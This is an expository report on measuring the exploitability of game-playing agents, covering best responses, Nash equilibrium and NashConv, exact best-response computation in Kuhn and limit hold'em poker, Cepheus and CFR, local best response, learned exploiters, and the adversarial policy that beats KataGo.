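# Exploitability, trained exploiters and league training in game AI

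## What it means to exploit a game-playing agent

The exploitability of a game-playing agent is how much it loses, relative to perfect play, against the opponent best suited to beating it. Developers have usually judged their agents by match results, such as the Go program AlphaGo's 4–1 win over the professional Lee Sedol in March 2016. A match result measures play only against the opponent faced, whereas exploitability depends on the opponent that does best against the agent, even if that opponent would lose to everyone else. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to amateurs.

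Researchers build opponents like this to measure an agent's weaknesses and to train the agent out of them. It is unclear whether this training makes the agent robust in general or only fixes the weaknesses that were found.

### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

The theory is simplest for two-player zero-sum games, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's policy, or strategy, gives the probability of each action in every situation the player can face. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given situation. Every fixed policy has at least one best response, which is a policy that does at least as well against it as any other.

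A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy also has the best worst-case average payoff, which is called the game value. *Student of Games* (Schmid, Moravčík and colleagues, 2021) calls such a policy a perfect defence because no opponent, even one who knows the policy in full, can push its average payoff below the game value. This guarantee depends on having two players with opposed interests. With three or more players it loses much of its meaning, and Schmid and colleagues consider it unclear how well equilibrium policies would do.

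Rock-paper-scissors is a simple example, with a win scored as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0. The rules treat both players alike, so the game value is 0, and the equilibrium policy plays each action a third of the time. If an agent instead plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, an opponent who knows these probabilities can calculate the expected score of each reply.

| Opponent always plays | Earns against the rock-heavy agent | Earns against the uniform policy |
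|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 |
| Paper | +0.25 | 0 |
| Scissors | −0.25 | 0 |

Against an agent that plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, always playing paper wins half the time and loses a quarter of the time, for an average payoff of 0.25. Mixing the three moves cannot earn more than the best single move, so "always paper" is the best response. The uniform policy, which plays each move equally often, cannot be exploited, but it also earns an average of 0 against every opponent, even one who always plays rock. Equilibrium policies do better in most games, because opponents can make mistakes that lower their payoff whatever the other side does. But an equilibrium policy doesn't adjust to win more from a particular opponent, and poker players have to decide when such an adjustment is worth the risk.

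### The formula, and a factor of two

Write $u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i})$ for the average payoff to player $i$ when that player uses policy $\pi_i$ and the opponent uses $\pi_{-i}$, and write $v_i^*$ for the game value to player $i$. Then

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi_i) = v_i^* - \min_{\pi_{-i}} u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}).$$

The minimum is player $i$'s payoff against a best response, because in a zero-sum game the opponent who earns the most leaves that player with the least. For the rock-heavy agent the formula gives 0 − (−0.25) = 0.25, and for the uniform policy it gives 0.

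In many games the two seats differ. One poker player acts before the other, for example, so a complete agent needs a policy for each seat, and researchers usually evaluate a pair of policies at once. NashConv is the sum of what each player would gain by switching to a best response. If $b_1$ is player 1's best response to $\pi_2$, and $b_2$ is player 2's best response to $\pi_1$, then

$$\text{NashConv}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = u_1(b_1, \pi_2) + u_2(b_2, \pi_1).$$

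The payoffs the players already receive cancel because they add up to zero. The game value cancels too, so one can compute the exploitability of a pair without first solving the game, as Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Approximate Exploitability*. The pair's exploitability is half of NashConv. With the rock-heavy policy in both seats, NashConv is 0.5 and the exploitability is 0.25, the same as for the single policy. If the rock-heavy policy faces the uniform one, only the rock-heavy policy can be exploited, so NashConv is 0.25 and the pair's exploitability is 0.125.

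Some papers, including *Last-Iterate Convergence with Full and Noisy Feedback in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2022), use "exploitability" for the whole sum instead of half of it, which would put the rock-heavy agent at 0.5. Anyone comparing numbers across papers has to check for this factor of two. This report always uses the halved figure.

Exploitability also can't always separate strong agents from weak ones. Timbers and colleagues give an example from chess, where an excellent player who loses to one clever line of play and an agent that resigns every game are equally exploitable, because a best responder beats both every time. For games that end in a plain win or loss, they suggest also looking at how hard the winning line is to find, for instance by measuring how much training an opponent needs before it starts to win.

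### Hidden information

In a game of perfect information, such as chess or Go, both players see the whole state of the game. In principle, a player in such a game never needs to randomize, because the best move stays the best even if the opponent knows it is coming.

Unlike chess, rock-paper-scissors has hidden (or imperfect) information. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this by describing it as a game in which players take turns. The first player writes a choice on a piece of paper and lays it face down, then the second does the same without knowing what the first wrote. If the first player writes "rock" every time, the second can predict the choice without seeing it, so the first has to randomize to keep it hidden.

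Poker works the same way. If a player bets only on strong hands, the opponent knows to fold when that player bets. An equilibrium policy therefore also bets some weak hands, often enough that folding to every bet is a mistake and seldom enough that calling every bet is too. Getting the frequencies right is hard because the reasoning is circular. As *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) explains, the right action depends on which cards the opponent probably holds. The opponent's earlier actions are evidence about those cards, but they depended on what the opponent could infer about the player's own cards. So a player cannot simply solve the current situation and ignore the rest of the game, which can be enormous. Heads-up no-limit Texas hold'em, the two-player form of poker with no cap on bet size, has more than $10^{160}$ decision points.

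Poker researchers report results in milli-big-blinds per hand (mbb/h), which are thousandths of the big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that open a hand. *OpenHoldem* (2020) gives the example of a player who always folds, losing 1,000 as the big blind and 500 as the small blind. The two roles alternate, so the average loss is 750 mbb/h. Margins between serious players are far smaller. The program Claudico lost to a team of professionals in 2015 by 91 mbb/h, and Moravčík and colleagues quote a description of that margin as "huge". Researchers measure exploitability in the same unit, as the amount per hand that a best responder would win.

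### Why a rating says little about the worst case

A set of players is non-transitive if A beats B and B beats C, yet C beats A. Rock, paper and scissors, taken as three players, are the standard case. Rating systems have no room for this. The Elo system, which chess and Go players use, assigns each player a single number $r$ and estimates the chance that player $i$ beats player $j$ from the difference:

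$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(r_j - r_i)/400}}.$$

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) shows that rock, paper and scissors all end up with the same Elo rating, so the Elo formula predicts a 50% win rate for every pairing, although paper always beats rock. It also shows that an agent's rating rises if one fills the pool with copies of an opponent it beats. The same kind of cycle occurred among real Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on a value network won 70% of its games against a version that relied on a policy network. The policy-network version won every game against an outside program called Zen, and Zen won 60% of its games against the value-network version. Elo ratings picked the wrong favourite in two of those three pairings.

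An exploitable agent can rank above an unexploitable one on a leaderboard. In a pool where everybody plays scissors, the rock-heavy agent earns 0.25 a game and the uniform policy earns nothing. Timbers and colleagues measured a less artificial case in Leduc poker, a miniature poker game that researchers use for testing. They trained an agent with a standard learning method, and it lost 0.72 per game against a policy close to equilibrium. Its NashConv was 4.78, which means best responders would have won about 2.39 per game, more than three times as much. A policy that picks its actions at random has a NashConv of 4.74 in the same game, so training had left the agent no harder to exploit than a random policy.

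*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proves that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. The strategies in the proof are artificial. Two players can signal about a thousand bits to each other through where they place their stones, before either has lost the chance to win or to lose, so strategies can identify each other and then win or lose according to any chosen table of results. Such strategies play Go poorly, and Czarnecki and colleagues hypothesise that cycles are widest among mediocre players and shrink towards the top, like a spinning top. The attack on KataGo counts against relying on cycles to fade among strong players. KataGo beats amateurs, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo, so a superhuman program is part of a three-way cycle. The hypothesis could still be right very close to perfect play, if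 KataGo is some way short of it.

### How game agents learn, and how search helps them

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and in self-play the opponent is a copy of the learner. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presents the standard example, AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. The network starts with random settings and is given only the rules. The program plays both sides of a game, then adjusts the network so that its estimates move towards the actual result (a win, draw or loss) and its move probabilities move towards the moves that a look-ahead search preferred. The adjusted network then plays the next games. Within 24 hours, AlphaZero reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and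 the Japanese game shogi. KataGo learns to play Go in much the same way but with less computation. Wu trained it on 4.2 million games over 19 days, using at most 28 graphics processors (*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, 2019).

The search in question is Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006. Older chess programs tried to check every move to a certain depth, whereas this method samples and spends its effort on the moves that look promising. It builds a tree of possible continuations from the current position, one position at a time. Each pass, or playout, starts at the top and walks down, and at every step it takes the move with the highest value of

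$$V + c \cdot P \cdot \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N}.$$

Here $V$ is the average estimated result of the positions explored so far after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for the move, $N$ is the number of playouts through it, $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total for all the moves at that point, and $c$ is a constant (1.1 in KataGo). A move scores well if its results so far are good, or if the network gives it a high probability and few playouts have tried it. When a playout reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the program adds it, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. After a set number of playouts, the program chooses its move based on how many went through each candidate. Researchers measure the search budget in visits, the number of positions the program examines before each move, and more visits mean stronger play. Wang and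 colleagues estimate that KataGo with no search plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

An agent trained by self-play can still be exploitable, even though its opponent improves whenever it does. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) argue in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that self-play assumes transitivity, treating a win over the latest copy as progress against every opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that starts with rock moves to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock, and each version beats the one before while none is any better overall. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, notes that self-play provably converges to equilibrium in zero-sum games of perfect information, but that with hidden information it can cycle and produce policies that are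 easy to exploit. Although Go is a game of perfect information, such proofs don't guarantee that KataGo is hard to exploit, because they concern idealized training and real training visits a tiny fraction of the game. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to find and remove the weaknesses that are easy to stumble on. The rest occur in positions that two copies of the same agent rarely reach.

Making an agent robust to an opponent built to beat it involves measuring how weak the agent is, finding the play that exposes the weakness, and retraining the agent until that play stops working. The retrained agent then has to be tested against a new exploiter that had no part in the retraining. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which researchers froze a set of trained policies and trained a new exploiter against each one. Each exploiter learned to win more than half its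 games. One of the policies had trained in a league, a population of opponents like the one DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, and the exploiter's success rate against it was about 94%.

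## Computing exploitability exactly

In a small enough game, a program can calculate the best response to a policy directly. Because the policy is fixed, the program can treat the agent's moves as random events with known probabilities. It then only needs to find the other player's action with the highest average payoff at each point in the game.

Hidden information complicates this. For example, a player holding a Queen has to act the same way whether the opponent holds a Jack or a King. The states that a player cannot tell apart form one information state, and a best response must take the same action in all of them.

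### The calculation, worked through in Kuhn poker

The standard method is a walk through the whole game tree, which contains every possible deal and every sequence of actions. On the way down, the program keeps a reach probability $r(h)$ for each state $h$. This is the probability that the deal and the fixed agent's own choices lead to $h$. It leaves out the best responder's choices, since those are what the program is trying to find. Where the game ends, the value of an information state $I$ to the best responder is

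$$V(I) = \sum_{h \in I} r(h)\, u(h),$$

where $u(h)$ is the best responder's payoff in state $h$. The program then passes these values back up the tree. At the best responder's own turns it keeps the action with the highest value. Where the agent or the dealer moves, it adds up the values of the branches, which needs no further weighting because $r(h)$ already contains the probabilities. The number that arrives at the top is the best responder's average payoff, and the actions kept along the way are the best response.

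Kuhn poker, which Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to compute exploitability by hand. The deck has a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players antes 1 and gets one card. The first player checks or bets 1. After a bet, the second player calls or folds. After a check, the second player either checks, which ends the betting, or bets 1, and then the first player calls or folds. The higher card wins unless someone folds, in which case the other player wins. The winner gains 2 if a bet was called and 1 otherwise, and the loser loses the same amount.

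Suppose the agent plays second. With the King, it bets after a check and calls a bet. With the Jack or the Queen, it checks after a check and folds to a bet. Each of the six possible deals has probability 1/6.

If the best responder holds the Jack and bets, the agent folds the Queen and calls with the King, so betting is worth 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × (−2) = −1/6. Checking loses the ante against either card and is worth −1/3, so the best responder bets. If the best responder holds the Queen and checks, and the agent then bets, the agent must hold the King because it never bets the Jack. The reach probability is therefore 0 for the state where the agent holds the Jack and 1/6 for the state where it holds the King. Calling is worth −1/3 and folding is worth −1/6, so the best responder folds.

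| Best responder's card | Value of betting | Value of checking | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | −1/6 | −1/3 | Bet |
| Queen | −1/6 | 0 | Check, then fold to a bet |
| King | +1/3 | +1/3 | Either |

The best values add up to 1/6 per hand. The game value for the first player is −1/18, because acting first is a disadvantage, so the agent gives up 1/6 + 1/18 = 2/9 per hand compared with equilibrium play. The best response always bluffs with the Jack, because the Jack can never win when cards are compared, and betting it wins the ante every time the agent folds a Queen.

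An equilibrium policy for the second seat removes this profit by bluffing with the Jack a third of the time after a check, and calling a bet with the Queen a third of the time. Against that policy, the same calculation gives −1/3 for the Jack whether the first player bets or checks, so the bluff no longer gains anything. The Queen is worth −1/9 and the King 7/18, for a total of −1/18, exactly the game value. The cautious agent loses 1/18 less per hand to the King than the equilibrium policy does, because it never calls the King's bets, but it loses far more to the other two cards.

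### Best responses in limit hold'em

The same calculation works for any finite game, but it takes longer as the game tree grows. Heads-up limit Texas hold'em is two-player poker with fixed bet sizes and a limited number of raises. Each player gets two private cards, and the players share up to five public ones. The game has about $9 \times 10^{17}$ states, so a program examining three billion per second would need ten years to go through them once. Until 2011 nobody had measured the exploitability of any serious program for this game. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games*, reduced the time for an exact calculation to about a day.

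Much of the speedup came from reordering the calculation. The ordinary walk follows each of the best responder's hands separately, and each time it looks up what the agent would do with every hand the agent might hold. These lookups return the same results every time, because the agent cannot see the best responder's cards. Johanson and colleagues instead walked a much smaller tree of only public events, meaning the bets and the shared cards. At each point, their program carries the reach probabilities of all the agent's possible hands (up to 1,326) and returns values for all the best responder's hands together. They estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

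At the end of a hand, the program sorts the possible hands by strength so that it doesn't have to compare every hand of one player with every hand of the other. Moving up to a slightly stronger hand only shifts a few of the opponent's hands from "ahead" to "behind". The program then corrects for hands that are impossible because both players would hold the same card. Treating suits as interchangeable where they make no strategic difference shrinks the public tree by another factor of 21.5. The remaining work splits into 24,570 independent pieces of about four and a half minutes each, which would take one processor 76 days, and Johanson and colleagues used 72 processors.

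For scale, always folding is exploitable for 750 mbb/h, always calling for 1,163 and always raising for 3,698, while professionals aim to win about 50 mbb/h. With the programmers' cooperation, Johanson and colleagues then measured the exploitability of entries from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition, in which Rockhopper had finished first.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb/h) | Exploitability (mbb/h) |
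|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean.IRO | −3 | 135 |
| Hyperborean.TBR | −1 | 141 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | – | 300 |
| GS6.IRO | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Hyperborean.IRO and PULPO both lost to Rockhopper by less than 10 mbb/h, but PULPO was almost three times as exploitable as Hyperborean.IRO. Rockhopper was more than twice as exploitable as either Hyperborean program. PULPO's designers had accepted some exploitability in return for winning more from weak opponents, and the program won the competition's other event, which ranked programs by total winnings. Even the lowest exploitability, 135 mbb/h, is more than two and a half times what a professional hopes to win. It is a worst case, because the best responder knows the agent's entire policy in advance. Johanson and colleagues thought an opponent without that knowledge was unlikely to win at close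 to this rate.

### Why a closer model of the game can give a worse policy

Most of these programs were exploitable because their designers had solved a smaller version of limit hold'em and used the resulting policy in the real game. The full game was too large for the equilibrium-finding methods of the time. Designers usually shrank it through card abstraction, which sorts hands of similar strength into groups and makes the program play every hand in a group the same way. As computers improved, teams used more and finer groups, assuming that a closer model would give a less exploitable policy.

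Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009), in *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, tested the assumption that a finer abstraction gives a less exploitable policy. They used Leduc poker, where they could compute exploitability exactly. The deck has two Jacks, two Queens and two Kings. Each player gets one private card, and after a round of betting the dealer turns up one shared card. A player who pairs it wins, and otherwise the higher card does. Solving an abstraction in which players knew only whether their private card was a King gave a first-seat policy exploitable for 272 millibets per hand, where a millibet is a thousandth of the smaller bet. In a finer abstraction, where players could tell Jacks, Queens and Kings apart, the exploitability rose to 360.

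A game can have several equilibria, so the solver might have found a highly exploitable one. Waugh and colleagues therefore computed the least exploitable equilibrium of the finer version, and its exploitability was still 358. Refining the betting abstraction could also increase exploitability. In a no-limit version of Leduc, a policy whose only bet was all-in had an exploitability of 238, and adding a pot-sized bet for both players raised this to 373.

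A small game shows how this happens. The row player chooses A or B, the column player chooses one of four actions, and the entries are the row player's payoffs.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 10 | 5 | 6 |

Suppose the abstract game allows the row player only B and the column player only c. The row player plays B, which earns at least 5 in the full game. Adding A to the row player's options refines the abstraction, and the solver switches to A because it earns 8 against an opponent limited to c. In the full game the opponent can play d, and A then earns 0.

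Refining the opponent can also do harm. In the full game, the row player's best policy plays B 8/9 of the time and guarantees 16/3, or about 5.33. If the abstract opponent has only a and b, any policy that plays B at least 5/8 of the time is an equilibrium, and the worst of these guarantees 3.75 in the full game. Adding c, which punishes B, changes the solution to playing B 6/11 of the time. The abstract opponent still lacks d, which punishes A, so this policy guarantees only about 3.27 in the full game.

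Waugh and colleagues proved that a finer abstraction cannot make the player who uses it more exploitable if the opponent in the model has no abstraction. But solving a game with even one unrestricted player is usually infeasible at the scale of real poker. When both players are abstracted, a finer abstraction can increase exploitability, and Waugh and colleagues expected this to be common in larger games. It seems not to be common in limit hold'em, at least with the usual methods. Johanson and colleagues tried four ways of grouping cards, and with each one exploitability fell steadily as the abstraction grew, though by less and less.

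When the solver ran for longer on the same abstract game, its policy kept improving in that game, but its exploitability in real hold'em fell at first and then slowly rose. The solver was fitting quirks of the abstraction. Solving a deliberately distorted game, in which the winner of each hand received 4% extra, cut exploitability from 267 to 261 mbb/h, possibly because the distortion masked some of the errors that the abstraction had introduced.

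### Counterfactual regret minimization and Cepheus

The competition teams' most widely used method for finding equilibria was counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which dates from 2007. The regret for an action is how much more it would have earned than the policy the player actually used, added up over all the rounds so far. Tammelin, Burch and colleagues (2015), in *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold’em*, write it as

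$$R^T(a) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big( v^t(a) - \sum_b \sigma^t(b)\, v^t(b) \Big),$$

where $v^t(a)$ is what action $a$ would have earned in round $t$ and $\sigma^t(b)$ is the probability the policy gave to action $b$. In the next round the player chooses among the actions with positive regret, in proportion to their regrets.

Suppose a learner in rock-paper-scissors starts by mixing the three actions equally and the opponent plays rock. Rock would have earned 0, paper 1 and scissors −1, and the learner averaged 0, so the regrets are 0, 1 and −1. The learner now plays paper every time. If the opponent switches to scissors, the learner earns −1, and the total regrets become 2 for rock, 1 for paper and 0 for scissors. In the third round the learner plays rock two thirds of the time and paper one third.

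A poker policy specifies a choice at each of trillions of points, so there are far too many policies to keep a regret for each. CFR instead keeps a separate set of regrets at every information state. It weights the payoffs there by the probability of reaching that state if the player plays to get there, as in the best-response calculation. Two copies of the learner play each other. Their current policies can keep cycling, but in a two-player zero-sum game their average policies over the whole run converge to an equilibrium. If neither player's average regret exceeds $\varepsilon$, neither can gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by leaving its average policy.

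Solving limit hold'em without abstraction required a faster variant of CFR, called CFR+. It resets negative regrets to zero, so the learner can play an action that did badly long ago again as soon as it becomes useful. In the rock-paper-scissors example, scissors would start the second round at 0 instead of −1 and end it at 1, so the learner would play scissors a quarter of the time in the third round. CFR+ also updates the whole game tree at every iteration, while most versions of CFR sample parts of it. AlphaZero and KataGo, by contrast, learned only from positions reached in their own self-play games.

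*Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) describes the resulting program, Cepheus, which the team had announced in January 2015. Limit hold'em has $3.19 \times 10^{14}$ decision points, or $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ after merging equivalent ones. Storing the regrets and the policy would have taken 262 terabytes, which compression reduced to about 11. The computation ran for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores and went through the game 1,579 times. Bowling and colleagues then measured Cepheus's exploitability with the fast best-response calculation of 2011 and found it to be 0.986 mbb/h.

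They call the game "essentially weakly solved". A game is weakly solved when somebody has found, for both players, a policy that earns at least the game value from the opening position. Cepheus falls just short of that, so Bowling and colleagues asked whether anyone could notice. They imagined a person who plays 200 hands an hour for 12 hours a day, every day for 70 years, and always makes the best response to Cepheus. That comes to about 61 million hands. The result of a single hand has a standard deviation of about 5,000 mbb, so luck alone would put this person's average winnings per hand below their expected value by at least

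$$1.64 \times \frac{5{,}000}{\sqrt{61{,}320{,}000}} \approx 1.05 \text{ mbb/h}$$

in one lifetime out of 20. An advantage of less than about 1 mbb/h can therefore disappear into luck even over a lifetime, and Bowling and colleagues took 1 as their threshold.

The measurement also shows that the game value, the dealer's winnings under perfect play, is between 87.7 and 89.7 mbb/h. More important for robustness, the figure of 0.986 holds against every possible opponent, including ones nobody has thought of building, which no number of test matches could establish.

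### What match results miss

Bowling and colleagues also played a series of earlier University of Alberta programs against Cepheus and compared the results with each program's exploitability.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb/h) | Loss to a best response (mbb/h) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27.4 | 298.1 |
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 266.8 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2010 | 10.8 | 135.4 |
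| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37.1 |

The 2009 program did slightly better in matches than the previous year's program, but its exploitability was 65% higher. Its designers had solved the game in separate fragments, which allowed a finer abstraction but gave no guarantee about the worst case. The last two programs used the same abstract game, and their results against Cepheus were within the margin of error of each other. But CFR-BR's designers had searched for the abstract policy that was least exploitable in the real game, which cut the worst-case loss by almost two thirds.

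Even a near-perfect opponent is therefore poor at revealing weaknesses, because equilibrium play does not adjust to exploit them. Its winnings are also hard to distinguish from luck. Over 100,000 ordinary hands, the 95% confidence interval is 31 mbb/h, wider than the gap between Cepheus and any program in the table. Human opponents made larger mistakes. After Cepheus went online, Bowling and colleagues sorted players with at least 500 hands into five groups by skill, and even the best group lost 87 mbb/h.

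Match results and exploitability can even rank agents in opposite orders. Timbers and colleagues report a case in Go with two agents trained like AlphaZero, one of which won only 23% of their games against each other. A trained exploiter won about 20% of its games against this weaker agent and about 40% against the stronger one. This evidence is less conclusive than in poker because a trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability. With a better training schedule, the exploiter's win rate rose to around 90%.

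Exact exploitability can fail to separate a good policy from a bad one. In Leduc poker, a policy from seven iterations of CFR+ has an exploitability of 1.01 and one that always folds has 1, but Timbers and colleagues found the CFR+ policy harder to learn to beat.

### Where exact computation stops

Limit hold'em, at roughly $10^{14}$ decision points, is about the largest game in which researchers have computed exact best responses to strong agents. No-limit hold'em has about $10^{160}$ and Go about $10^{170}$, and shortcuts like those Johanson and colleagues found come nowhere near making the computation feasible in these games. The agent also has to be quick, because the calculation needs its action probabilities at every information state. Bowling and colleagues could not measure the exploitability of PsOpti4, a limit hold'em program from 2003, because it takes too long to choose its actions.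 For larger games or slower agents, researchers have to search for a good opponent or train one, and its winnings are only a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

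## Estimating exploitability in games too large to search

The winnings of an opponent found by search or training can understate an agent's exploitability but, apart from luck in the games played, never overstate it. Any opponent $\hat b$ that a search turns up is a legal policy, and no legal policy earns more on average against the agent's policy $\pi$ than the best response $b$ does:

$$u(\hat b, \pi) \le u(b, \pi).$$

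Poker players swap seats every hand, so the game value averages out to zero and an opponent's winnings against an agent are a lower bound on the agent's exploitability. If an opponent wins 500 mbb/h, the agent is exploitable for at least that much. If the best opponent found only breaks even, the agent may be close to perfect or the search may have been poor.

### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, introduced a cheap search method for poker called local best response (LBR). It needs the agent's action probabilities for every hand the agent could hold, but it doesn't see the agent's cards. LBR has no policy prepared in advance. It plays ordinary hands against the agent and works out each action when its turn comes:

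1. At the start of a hand, it gives equal probability to every pair of cards the agent could hold.
2. After each action $a$ by the agent, it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of each pair $h$ by $\sigma(a \mid h)$, the probability that the agent takes that action with that pair, and rescales so that the total is 1.
3. On its own turn, it calculates its chance $w$ of having the better hand at the end, going through every way the remaining public cards could fall.
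4. It estimates the value of calling and of each bet size, assuming that the agent either folds at once or calls, and that both players then check or call to the end. It takes the option with the highest value, or folds if no option is worth more than zero.

Folding counts as zero. If LBR has to put in $c$ to call, calling is worth $w \cdot \text{pot} - (1-w)\,c$. A bet of $x$ on top of that is worth

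$$f \cdot \text{pot} + (1-f)\big(w'(\text{pot}+x) - (1-w')(c+x)\big),$$

where $f$ is the probability that the agent folds and $w'$ is LBR's chance of winning against the hands that don't fold.

Suppose the pot is 6 big blinds on the last betting round, and LBR holds a hand that loses to everything. The agent was equally likely to have a strong hand or a weak one, and it bets half of its strong hands and checks all its weak ones. When it checks, the probability that it has a strong hand falls from 1/2 to 1/3 by Bayes' rule. If the agent folds all its weak hands to a bet of 6 and calls with the strong ones, the bet is worth 2/3 × 6 − 1/3 × 6 = 2 big blinds. Checking is worth nothing, so LBR bluffs.

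LBR computes the probabilities in step 2 exactly, with no card abstraction. Its only approximation is the assumption about future betting, which reduces the computation needed but can also make LBR miss weaknesses. Lisý and Bowling ran LBR against programs from the Annual Computer Poker Competition and measured its winnings in mbb/h. In the rows marked "last two rounds", LBR could only check or call before those rounds.

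| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, all four rounds | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 |
| 56 bet sizes, all four rounds | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 |
| Pot-sized bet or all-in, last two rounds | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| 56 bet sizes, last two rounds | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

In its best setting, LBR won more than four times as much from each of these programs as it would have won if they had folded every hand, although Slumbot and Act1 had finished second and third in the 2016 competition. Most of the winnings came from bet sizes that the programs' own abstractions included, so Lisý and Bowling blamed the card abstraction more than the betting abstraction.

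Giving LBR more bet sizes sometimes lowered its winnings. Against Hyperborean 2013 it won 1,048 when it could only fold or call, and 619 when it could also choose among 56 bet sizes in every round. Extra options could never lower the winnings of a true best response, because it could ignore them. LBR chooses whichever option looks best assuming no further betting, so it makes large bets early, which makes the agent fold while the pot is still small.

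The simplest case is an agent that always calls. When each player has 200 big blinds, the best response waits until all the cards are out, then goes all-in if it is more likely than not to be ahead. This earns about 50 big blinds per hand. LBR goes all-in as soon as its chance of winning passes 50%, even if later cards could put it behind, and earned 34. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two rounds, it earned 49.

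The settings also affect which program looks weaker. Act1 lost less than Slumbot in three rows of the table but three times as much in the row where LBR could use 56 bet sizes throughout. Even a consistent ordering would not have proved that one program was less exploitable, because a program with a lower bound of 2,597 could have a true exploitability above 4,020.

LBR can also lose to an exploitable agent. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that distinguished between all hands but had solved the game with only four actions: fold, call, a pot-sized bet and all-in. LBR lost 536 mbb/h to it when restricted to the same actions, although an exact best response with those actions wins 90 mbb/h. When LBR could use 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403 mbb/h, because the program had to treat unfamiliar bets as familiar ones.

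DeepStack avoids a fixed abstraction by solving the current situation afresh at every turn, with a neural network estimating the value of positions further ahead. Moravčík and colleagues tried four LBR settings against it, and LBR lost between 383 and 775 mbb/h. It lost 602 in the setting that allowed bets only in the round after the first three public cards, where DeepStack depends most on its network. Moravčík and colleagues concluded only that finding DeepStack's flaws takes a more sophisticated search, which seems right. The setting in which LBR did worst against DeepStack won more than 3,300 from each of the three competition programs it faced, so DeepStack probably doesn't share their large errors, though an agent can beat LBR by 500 mbb/h and still be exploitable.

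### Learning a best response

LBR's assumption about checks and calls has no obvious equivalent outside poker. Timbers and colleagues replaced it with learning. Against a fixed policy, finding a best response is a learning problem for a single player. Their method, ISMCTS-BR, combines the tree search and training of AlphaZero with LBR's use of the agent's probabilities:

1. Freeze the agent, so that its policy no longer changes.
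2. On the exploiter's turn, use Bayes' rule to calculate the exact probability of every hidden state, given the agent's policy and everything the exploiter has seen. Draw one hidden state at random with these probabilities.
3. Walk down the search tree from that state. At the exploiter's turns, choose the action by a formula like AlphaZero's. At the agent's turns, draw the action from the agent's own policy.
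4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. As in AlphaZero, a neural network evaluates each new position, and the visit counts decide the action.
5. After the game, train the network as AlphaZero does, on the result and the visit counts.

AlphaZero's search assumes an opponent who plays as well as AlphaZero does. The tree in ISMCTS-BR contains the agent's actual mistakes, so the search can learn to steer towards them. The exploiter cannot use the hidden cards it draws in step 2, because it keeps one set of averages for all the states it cannot tell apart. An older version of this search drew the cards with the wrong probabilities because it ignored the agent's earlier actions, and it does not converge to a best response however long it runs.

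The hidden states must be few enough to enumerate, as the possible pairs of cards in hold'em are. The method also requires the agent's action probabilities. If these are unavailable or slow to compute, Timbers and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate the agent, or querying the agent repeatedly. Either approximation makes the exploiter weaker, but its winnings against the real agent are still a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

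They checked the method on simple policies in limit hold'em, where exact values are available. The table gives NashConv (twice the exploitability) in big blinds per hand. The learned method appears twice because the 2020 and 2022 versions report different results.

| Agent's policy | Exact value | LBR | ISMCTS-BR (2020) | ISMCTS-BR (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fold | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
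| Always call | 2.33 | 2.31 | 1.61 | 2.27 |
| Random | 8.80 | 5.69 | 8.71 | 7.96 |

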